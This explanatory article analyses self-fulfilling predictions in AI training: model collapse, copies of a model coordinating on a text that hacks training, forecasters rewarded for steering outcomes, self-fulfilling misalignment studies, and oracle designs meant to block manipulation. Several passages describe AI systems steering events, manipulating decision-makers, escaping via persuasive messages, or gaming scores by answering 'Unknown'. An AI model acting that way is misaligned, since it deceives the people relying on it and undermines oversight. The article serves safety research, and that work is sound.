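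Johannes Treutlein illustrated this with three deliberately unrealistic loops. In the simplest, a copy of the model produces one word in response to a fixed prompt, the developers train the model for one step on that word, and the process repeats. Suppose a model completes the sentence about solar cell materials with "pyrite" 60 percent of the time and "hematite" 40 percent, and, to simplify, that each step moves it a tenth of the way toward certainty about the word just produced. The probability of "pyrite" then rises to 64 percent after "pyrite" and falls to 54 percent after "hematite". Weighted by how often each word occurs, the average change is zero. Over many steps, however, the probability moves up and down at random until the model is nearly certain of one word and produces almost nothing else.

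*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains this kind of drift with a die. You roll a fair die ten times, then reweight it so that each number comes up as often as it did in those rolls. If you rolled no 2s, the new die can never produce one. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number 73 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure can remove more numbers but never restore one, so eventually the die always shows the same face.

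*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) shows that when a model trains only on its own output, its distribution collapses to a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original probability. This drift makes the text perfectly predictable, as steering toward easy predictions would, but the two can end at different outcomes. In the earlier example, strange articles followed "pyrite" and a clear one followed "hematite", so a steering model would reliably end at "hematite", while drift ends at "pyrite" 60 percent of the time.

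In another of Treutlein's loops, the model predicts a number n, and the developers then train it to predict n + 1. If it starts at 7, it learns to predict 8, then 9, and the numbers grow without limit. No number equals itself plus one, so the loop has no fixed point. If the developers instead use n + 1 modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit, the predictions go from 7 to 8 to 9, return to 0, and keep cycling.

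A model can avoid the cycle if it can spread its probability over several answers. Giving each of the ten digits a 10 percent chance is a fixed point, because adding one to every digit leaves the percentages unchanged. The runaway loop has no such fixed point, because it is impossible to spread probability evenly over infinitely many numbers.

Treutlein thought present-day models would behave this way. Each model adjusts to the text it is trained on, and the series of models may settle at a fixed point or in a cycle that nobody chose and that might be undesirable.

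### How closed is the loop in practice?

Real training corpora still contain a great deal of human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6 percent on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5 percent on the least central, such as those of small businesses.

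*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many of the sampled pages were old, and among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center puts the share at 35 percent.

Method may explain some of the gap between the two estimates. Pew counted the pages that a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for their errors. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. The true share is therefore quite uncertain, but it is large and rising. Both estimates count text from any model, and people decided what to publish, so this feedback loop is much looser than Treutlein's.

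The effect of retraining a model on its own outputs depends on whether developers keep the older text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models get worse without limit if each generation's output replaces the previous corpus, but that the damage stays bounded if developers add the output to what they already have. Each new crawl of the web also brings in fresh human writing. *Position* (2025) argues that public discussion has turned model collapse into an oversimplified threat, and counts eight definitions of the term in the research, some of which conflict.

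So human text should keep the drift weak for widely discussed subjects, but the drift could be stronger for obscure ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that performance on rare subjects deteriorates early. Models may also have written most of the recent pages on a rare subject.

### Copies that decide alike

The drift described so far can happen without the model reasoning about anything. Treutlein also worried about a model that works out where its training text came from. If copies of the model wrote part of the corpus, and copies tend to give similar answers, the model might treat its own answer as evidence of what they wrote.

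Suppose people write half of the texts about solar cells and name hematite in 40 percent of their half, while copies of the model write the rest and name hematite as often as the model predicts it. As before, the same clear article always follows "hematite", and one of 1,000 equally likely strange articles follows "pyrite". A model that treats the corpus as fixed ends up giving "hematite" a probability of 40 percent, with an average loss of 6.95 bits on the name and article together.

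A model that assumes its copies will predict whatever it predicts can do better by answering about 94 percent. The copies would then write "hematite" so often that it appeared in 67 percent of the whole corpus, and the average loss would fall to 4.69 bits. The same calculation made 100 percent the best-scoring forecast for the crowdfunding campaign, except that here the prediction affects the outcome because the copies predict alike, not because anyone reads it.

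Ordinary training would work against this answer. Once the corpus exists, a prediction of 67 percent has a loss about half a bit lower than one of 94 percent, so gradient descent would push the prediction back down. But it wouldn't correct a model that had jumped to a different fixed point. Treutlein's example is a text that hacks the training process and makes itself the only training example. Even a model that optimizes only its next prediction might reason that if it predicts this text, its earlier copies probably did too, so the text is what comes next. If all the copies reason this way, the prediction is correct and the loss is zero.

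Treutlein thought that training might make models more aware of such dependences, even if it never directly rewarded that awareness. This is speculative. The model would have to know that its copies wrote much of the text and reason as if it were choosing for them. A model that just predicted what its copies wrote would have no reason to pick the hacking text.

As a remedy, he proposes ordering the models so that an initial group learns only from human text and each later group learns only from the output of earlier groups. The initial group has no incentive to coordinate with its copies, because none of them wrote its training text. The next group predicts models that had no such incentive, and the same holds for each later group. Any chain of models simulating other models also ends at the human text, so each group has one distribution to learn rather than several possible fixed points.

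For this to work, each model would need information about its place in the order. A commenter objected that the problem comes back as soon as someone asks a model to simulate itself. Treutlein suggested that retraining each model from scratch on the newest text might also help. Its training data would then already include its predecessors' outputs, which would make it harder for the model to reason as if its own choice could determine theirs.

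*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that order also helps against ordinary drift in networks of models that learn from each other's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether its data come, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that model learned only from stable sources.

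Developers roughly follow Treutlein's order, without trying to, when they train a new model on last year's web, but they depart from it when they train a model on answers it has just written.

### Ratings from people

The argument from fixed text fails for human ratings because training rewards any effect on the reader that raises the rating. That effect depends on when people give the rating. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how likely they are to finish an online course. If the student rates the answer immediately, training favors an answer that pleases or convinces, whether or not the forecast comes true. If the student waits until the course is over and rates the forecast by its squared error, training rewards forecasts that make the result easier to predict by encouraging or discouraging the student. If students responded to forecasts as the campaign's backers did, the chatbot would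 score best by telling every student that they were certain to finish, and a fifth would then drop out.

Raters typically judge an answer soon after reading it, so training on their ratings gives more reason to worry about flattery and persuasion than about self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Forecasts graded on real outcomes

Grading forecasts by what happened seems much closer to the Predict-O-Matic. If a model's answers affect outcomes, reinforcement learning can teach it to steer them. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters, but most used questions that had already been resolved, so no answer could have changed the outcome.

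In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before it closed and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model went through these past questions once, in chronological order, with every outcome already in the data set. They called this "online" training. On 1,265 later questions, their best system had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

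In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) write that researchers prefer questions about past events because waiting for events to resolve is "too slow as a feedback loop for training". They had language models turn news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They trained a model on events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from May to August.

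One of their results shows how a model can learn to avoid difficult predictions. The model had to name an answer and state its confidence. When the reward was only a version of squared error, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. That answer scores about zero with almost no risk, while a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right averages only 0.01. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share to about 4 percent. The model learned to choose what it would be graded on, though this isn't steering, because the answer doesn't affect the event.

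Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes work by the forecasting company Mantic on about 10,000 questions whose outcomes were "known to us but not to the model". In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used resolved events. They trained a model to search an archive of dated news articles and forecast the same event on several dates, using only articles available by each date. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining data. That could inflate the scores, but it wouldn't reward the model for steering outcomes.

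The exception is the system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At eight each evening, a model forecasts events that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes 24 and a half hours later, and trains the model on them. It drops questions whose outcomes it can't find in time, about 36 percent on average.

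| Work | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | Resolved before training? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 10,000 real, 100,000 generated | Yes | Squared error fell from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | About 52,000 | Yes | Competitive with much larger models |
| Thinking Machines | 120 billion | About 10,000 | Yes | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 |
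| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 events on several dates | Yes | Squared error fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |
| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | 500 a day for 8 days | No | Accuracy and calibration improved |

These scores aren't comparable. On Mantic's scale, always saying 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for all of an event's possible outcomes, and by that measure an even split between the outcomes scored 0.771.

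*FutureWorld* is online training in the full sense, because the model makes its forecasts before the outcomes are settled. But no forecast can change the weather in Dallas, and the other forecasts can't affect outcomes either if they stay in storage until the software grades them. In that case, the system has open outcomes but no audience, and rewarding steering requires both.

### What would publishing the forecasts change?

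Ye and colleagues prove that, for given evidence, their update pushes the model toward honest probabilities. The proof assumes that the forecasts are independent of the outcome once the evidence is given. That assumption fails if people read a forecast and act on it.

Suppose a company published a model's forecast for each crowdfunding campaign and kept training the model on the results. The strength of the model's incentive to steer those results would depend on how training compared its forecasts. *FutureWorld* uses GRPO, which here compares four forecasts of the same event. If the company published one of the four, its effect on the result would mostly cancel out, because all four would be scored against that same result. The model would then settle near the honest forecast of 60 percent.

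The best system that Turtel and colleagues trained used a different method, ReMax, which they describe as comparing each score with a separately learned baseline. Such a baseline doesn't change with the outcome of the current campaign, so it can't remove the published forecast's influence. If the company published one of four forecasts at random, the model's forecasts would settle at about 63 percent. If the model made only one forecast per campaign and the company published it, the incentive would apply in full, and the forecasts would move toward 100 percent.

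Repeated forecasts would add another incentive, because a model that forecasts the same event every month could use a published early forecast to make the later ones easier. Ye and colleagues reward each forecast only for its own score, so their training wouldn't directly encourage this. They leave giving earlier steps credit for later scores to future work. That would be a sensible improvement for a private forecaster, but it would reward a public one for influencing events over time.

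A published forecast could also return to the model as evidence. Han and colleagues let their models search the web, including betting sites, and acknowledge that the odds there can help. If traders had followed the model's last forecast, the odds would partly repeat it, and the model would then use those odds in its next forecast. The forecasts and the odds could reinforce each other even if the model had no incentive to steer. A model that placed real bets would have the motive that the economist in the parable described, but Turtel and colleagues only simulated bets. They estimated a profit of $52 on bets that cost $433, assuming the bets didn't move prices.

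### Text about misbehaving AI

Predictions about AI can also come true through training, even when no one gains from it. People have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive their makers or seek power. A language model learns from this text how an AI system is likely to behave, and developers then ask it to act as an AI assistant. If it misbehaves because of what it learned, the text has helped cause the behavior it describes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The prediction helps bring about its own outcome, but the model isn't choosing an answer for its effect on the score.

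Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on a different mix of text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of machine-written documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems misbehaved in the documents for one model and behaved well in those for the other. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

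The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios, so that the researchers could test whether any effect generalized to the rest.

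| What the model read | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in the other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The harmful effect is the weakest of these results. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50 percent of the time, so 51 percent hardly shows a preference for misbehavior, and the extra stories had no effect on the scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that training text affects the model's choices at all is much stronger, since removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices in both sets of scenarios and adding good examples reduced them far more.

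Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model that had read ordinary web text. Even the model that had read extra stories of misbehavior did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training.

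OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training, mostly in mathematics and programming, but no safety training. Before the reasoning training, the copies differed in the expected order on the scenarios from the earlier study, but by less than in that study. These differences tended to disappear after the reasoning training.

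In more realistic tests, the stories made no consistent difference. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference between the three models' averages. In conversation, both copies trained on the stories did as well as the third or better, and on one test the copy trained on stories about misbehaving AI did best. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. The researchers added the stories only after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't rule out a more lasting effect from text that appears throughout pretraining.

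In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that anything one group writes is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and that warnings about AI do more good than harm. If later experiments show a serious problem, the group would rather have developers clean their training data than ask everyone to stop discussing the risk. The experiments so far are consistent with this view. Tice and colleagues needed about five billion tokens of stories to raise the rate of bad choices by six percentage points, and adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI.

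## What other ways are there to ask for predictions without rewarding steering?

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads, and the answers people do read are forecasts for a world where nobody read them. Other proposals try to avoid these drawbacks by restricting the possible answers, changing the question, rewarding the forecaster differently, or letting people choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

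### Short lists of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list that people have checked beforehand. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People can read and grade every answer, and the oracle can't write a persuasive message to help it escape, because no such message is on the list.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list contains companies, and the oracle is asked whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is 1 if the company it names comes first, 0 if that company comes last, and evenly spaced amounts in between.

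The short list does not prevent steering. In an invented example, the list has two companies, one large and one small. If nobody hears an answer, the large company has a 70 percent chance of doing better. Naming it raises that chance to 75 percent. Naming the small company leads investors to rush to buy its shares, which gives it a 90 percent chance of doing better. An oracle that maximizes its reward will name the small company, even though that company would probably have done worse if nobody had heard an answer.

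Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best. If naming the small company raised its chance only from 30 to 40 percent, the large company would still be the best answer. A low-bandwidth oracle would then give the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, and nobody would have to hide the answer. But operators can't tell whether a question qualifies without knowing roughly how people will react, and the condition excludes the questions where steering would matter most.

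Short lists also limit what people can ask. If operators trust only messages of up to 5 bits, the oracle can choose among 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so the operators might ask two oracles for half the answer each. This is safe if they can grade one half before they ask for the other. If they can only grade the halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

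### Questions about a world without AI

Steven Byrnes suggested asking how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. He wanted a system that doesn't reason about the effects of its output. The system's answer doesn't exist in that world, so the system doesn't need to work out what effects it would have. He also expected such answers to be less strange, and less hostile to people, than the plans of an AI pursuing a goal.

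Asking about an imagined world doesn't require hiding any answers, but nobody can grade the predictions, because the imagined world never produces an outcome. The wording therefore helps only if the model already answers hypothetical questions honestly. As Hudson and Treutlein showed with their comparison to Harry Potter, an oracle could answer a question about an imaginary world while choosing its words for their effect on the real one.

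There is also a mathematical difficulty, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues discuss in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The probability of a cure given some condition is the probability of both, divided by the probability of the condition. If the system's data make it certain that advanced AI exists, the condition "there is no advanced AI" has probability zero. The answer is then zero divided by zero, so every number fits the definition, and a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives.

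Bengio and colleagues' own example is more modest. They ask the system to assume that somebody deletes its answer immediately, which is unusual but possible. They also propose that a second copy of the system estimate whether showing people the answer could cause harm, without being able to change the answer.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

Many forecasts affect events because somebody makes a decision after hearing them. To avoid this, a company can ask how likely a product is to succeed if it launches now, and how likely if it waits. Each question fixes the decision, so the forecast can't change the outcome by changing the decision.

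This works only if the options are specific enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal. The professor would then order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true.

A forecaster can also improve its score by influencing which option people choose. In the earlier example of two options with 50 and 25 percent chances of success, falsely giving the better one 20 percent led people to choose the other, which cut the expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that people make only one decision, so they see an outcome for only one of the forecasts. Hudson builds on work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule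 that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

In 2011, Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and others showed that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by taking every option with some probability. To see why this works, let D₁ and D₂ be the chances of taking each option, and L₁ and L₂ the expected penalties for the two forecasts. Ordinary scoring gives an expected penalty of

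D₁L₁ + D₂L₂,

which the forecaster can lower by shifting the decision toward the more predictable option. If the decision-maker divides each penalty by the chance of taking that option, the expected penalty becomes L₁ + L₂. The decision has dropped out, and each forecast does best if it is honest.

Suppose the decision-maker takes the option with the higher forecast 99 percent of the time and the other option 1 percent of the time. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Forecasting 20 percent instead of 50 for the better option now adds 0.09 to that penalty, and the forecaster gains nothing from changing the decision.

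The drawback is that the decision-maker must actually take the worse option one time in a hundred, even if it could be disastrous. When that happens, the forecaster's penalty is 100 times as large as usual, so the scores depend heavily on rare events. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training needs more data as the probability of taking an option shrinks.

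### Paying for good results

Chen, Kash and Ruberry also studied a method that avoids random decisions, in which one expert recommends an option. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what else the decision-maker can learn from such an expert.

An expert rewarded for accurate predictions may recommend a worse option because its outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the best option leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest prediction scores 0.1 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one. The expert will therefore recommend the bad option.

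Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving or selling the expert shares in the project, which pay more if it goes well. To learn how well the expert expects it to go, the decision-maker can offer shares at a range of prices. An expert who thinks each share will pay $60 buys only those that cost less than $60. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision-maker can't reward honesty about much more than the recommended option's expected value without distorting the recommendation. This rules out rewarding honesty about how uncertain that value is or how likely a particular outcome is.

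This method is reasonable for hiring a consultant but worrying for an oracle, because it gives the oracle a stake in what happens. It also requires somebody to define a good result precisely, which is hard. Hudson points out that the method can also fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or ability to report them honestly. For example, if the shares paid out according to the decision-maker's reported satisfaction, the oracle would gain by manipulating the decision-maker.

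### Predictors that compete

Hudson's solution, a joint scoring rule, uses at least two predictors and rewards each for being more accurate than the others. With two predictors, A and B, and squared error, A's score is B's error minus A's error, and B's score is the reverse, so the scores always add up to zero. If the decision-maker takes a more predictable option, both errors fall, and the benefit cancels out.

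The decision-maker also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. The simplest rule is to believe the more favorable forecast for each option, then take the option that looks best. Here are the results for the two options with 50 and 25 percent chances of success, if both predictors are honest about the worse option.

| Forecasts for the better option | Option taken | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
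| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A says 50%, B says 50% | Better | 0 | 0 |
| A says 20%, B says 50% | Better | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| A says 20%, B says 20% | Worse | 0 | 0 |

If B is honest, A can only lose by lying, because the decision-maker believes B and tests A's false forecast. If both lie, the decision-maker takes the worse option, but either predictor could gain 0.09 by telling the truth instead. If both exaggerate and give the worse option a 90 percent chance, A could likewise gain about 0.42 by correcting its forecast to 25 percent, because the decision-maker would still believe B and take that option.

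Hudson proves that under this kind of zero-sum competition between predictors, the decision-maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that option are honest. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Forecasts for the other options may still be wrong. Hudson also proves that no other rule that treats all outcomes alike gives this guarantee, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

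The method works even with very many options. A binary search over groups of options finds the best of 1,000 in about ten comparisons. In principle, one comparison is enough if a predictor first predicts which option the decision-maker will choose and the decision-maker then compares that option with all the rest.

Hudson tested the rule in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately rewarded manipulation by training on the full derivative, which includes each forecast's effect on the decision. Forecast accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving with competition, but without it accuracy eventually fell and the results stopped improving. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster than training that only removed the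 incentive to manipulate.

The proofs assume that the predictors share the same information. Two copies of one model come close to this, but if they reason acausally, each might assume that the other will give the same answer. Both would then expect a payoff of zero whatever they say, so the score would give them no reason to be honest. They also couldn't gain by steering together, which is an improvement on scoring each one separately for accuracy.

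The decision-maker still has to know which outcomes to ask about, because honest forecasts can favor different choices depending on how they group outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company that can keep its old software or install an update. The company values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The update has a 20 percent chance of a major failure, compared with 5 percent for the old software. If the forecasts distinguish success, minor failure and major failure, the old software has the higher expected value, at 7.9 against 7.4. If they group all failures together, and the company treats both kinds as equally likely, the update has the higher expected value, at 7.75 against 7.4.

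Their remedy is a "second opinion". One predictor proposes a set of outcomes, and another may split them more finely. If the split changes the decision, the second predictor gets a reward and the first gets a penalty. Both also have an incentive to keep the set simple. The researchers described this game in a prompt and asked Claude Opus 5 to choose software tests for a weaker model that had to pick the better of two programs. It chose fewer and more useful tests than it did in response to ordinary requests. This suggests that current models can identify information that matters to a decision, but the experiment doesn't test steering, because the choice of tests can't change which program is better.

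### Scientist AI

All these methods try to make honesty the best strategy for a predictor that is trying to maximize its score, whereas Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is meant to have no such aim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that even a pure predictor might be able to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. It proposes training the system on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the outside world, towards a goal that allows only one correct probability for each question. The system should also keep no memory between questions.

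The 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explains how a question can have one correct answer even if several forecasts would come true. It treats publishing a forecast as an action. A separate program queries the predictor for the probability of a bank run if the newspaper prints 10 percent, then if it prints 20 percent, and so on. Each of these questions has a single answer, and the predictor doesn't have to guess what the newspaper will print.

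In the earlier bank-run example, the program would find that forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if published. It could then follow a rule of choosing the forecast that makes a run least likely, here 10 percent, as long as its developers had stated the rule openly and people could audit it. If no forecast would be accurate, the program can choose the one with the smallest error. If the chance of a crowd at the beach drops from 90 to 10 percent when the forecast reaches 50, the program would publish 50 percent, which is 40 points too high.

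The program also compares publishing a forecast with staying silent, and withholds the forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10 percent if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing a forecast of 90 percent would raise the chance to 90 percent, multiplying the odds by 81, so the program would almost certainly block it. But this safeguard assumes that silence is the cautious choice, and withholding a warning about an epidemic could be more dangerous than publishing it.

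One of the paper's examples shows why accuracy alone can't prevent steering over many rounds. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor publishes a chance between 25 and 75 percent that it will go up, that becomes the true chance. The predictor could push the number toward 10 by saying 75 percent whenever it was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above, and every forecast would be correct.

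The paper's ideal predictor must treat mirror-image situations alike. If it gives a 75 percent chance of a rise at +5, it must give a 75 percent chance of a fall at −5. The prediction at −5 would push the number away from 10, so the predictor can't steer toward 10 from both positions. It could still steer toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap. It also acknowledges that it would be hard to test from a system's answers whether its training met the condition.

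Scientist AI is still largely a specification. The design requires developers to label each item in the data as an established fact or something that somebody said, but the paper doesn't give a complete method for doing this. The design also rules out starting from a pretrained language model, so developers couldn't get the proposed guarantees by adding a new program to an existing chatbot. The safety argument covers only one predictor at a time, not what happens when several interact.

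### Should people choose among self-fulfilling forecasts?

Someone replied to Byrnes that ignoring a prediction's effects isn't always desirable. For example, telling people that they won't think about ice cream makes them think about it. They argued that the most useful system gives predictions that tend to stay true after people hear them. This is a strong objection to relying only on counterfactual forecasts, because investors in the toy market who read a forecast of 6 and then see a profit of 7.8 have good reason to complain.

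Byrnes thought a system that chooses its output for its effects is pursuing a goal, even if the goal is only to answer the question. People would have to make sure it had the right goal before trusting it. Letting people choose among self-fulfilling forecasts partly addresses this concern, because the predictor only has to estimate each forecast's effects.

But choosing a forecast can then mean choosing what happens. Almost everyone would prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open. But if an election had several possible forecasts that would each come true if published, and they led to different winners, whoever chose the forecast would choose the winner. A fairer rule might be to publish a forecast that comes true without changing the winner, the kind described in the analysis of polls that Sempere quotes.

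Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, repeat a warning from medical research that even a correct forecast can do harm if it leads to a bad action. If every forecast that would come true leads doctors to withhold treatment, choosing among those forecasts won't save the patient. People may do better to choose the treatment first and ask for a forecast given that choice.

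The predictor could still influence the choice by giving false estimates for forecasts that nobody publishes. If it wrongly reported that printing 10 percent would cause a bank run, the newspaper might print 90 percent instead. A run would probably follow, and nobody would find out what printing 10 percent would have done. The untested option in a business decision poses the same problem, so competing predictors could help here. Each would estimate the effect of every possible forecast, and the newspaper would decide which forecast to print.
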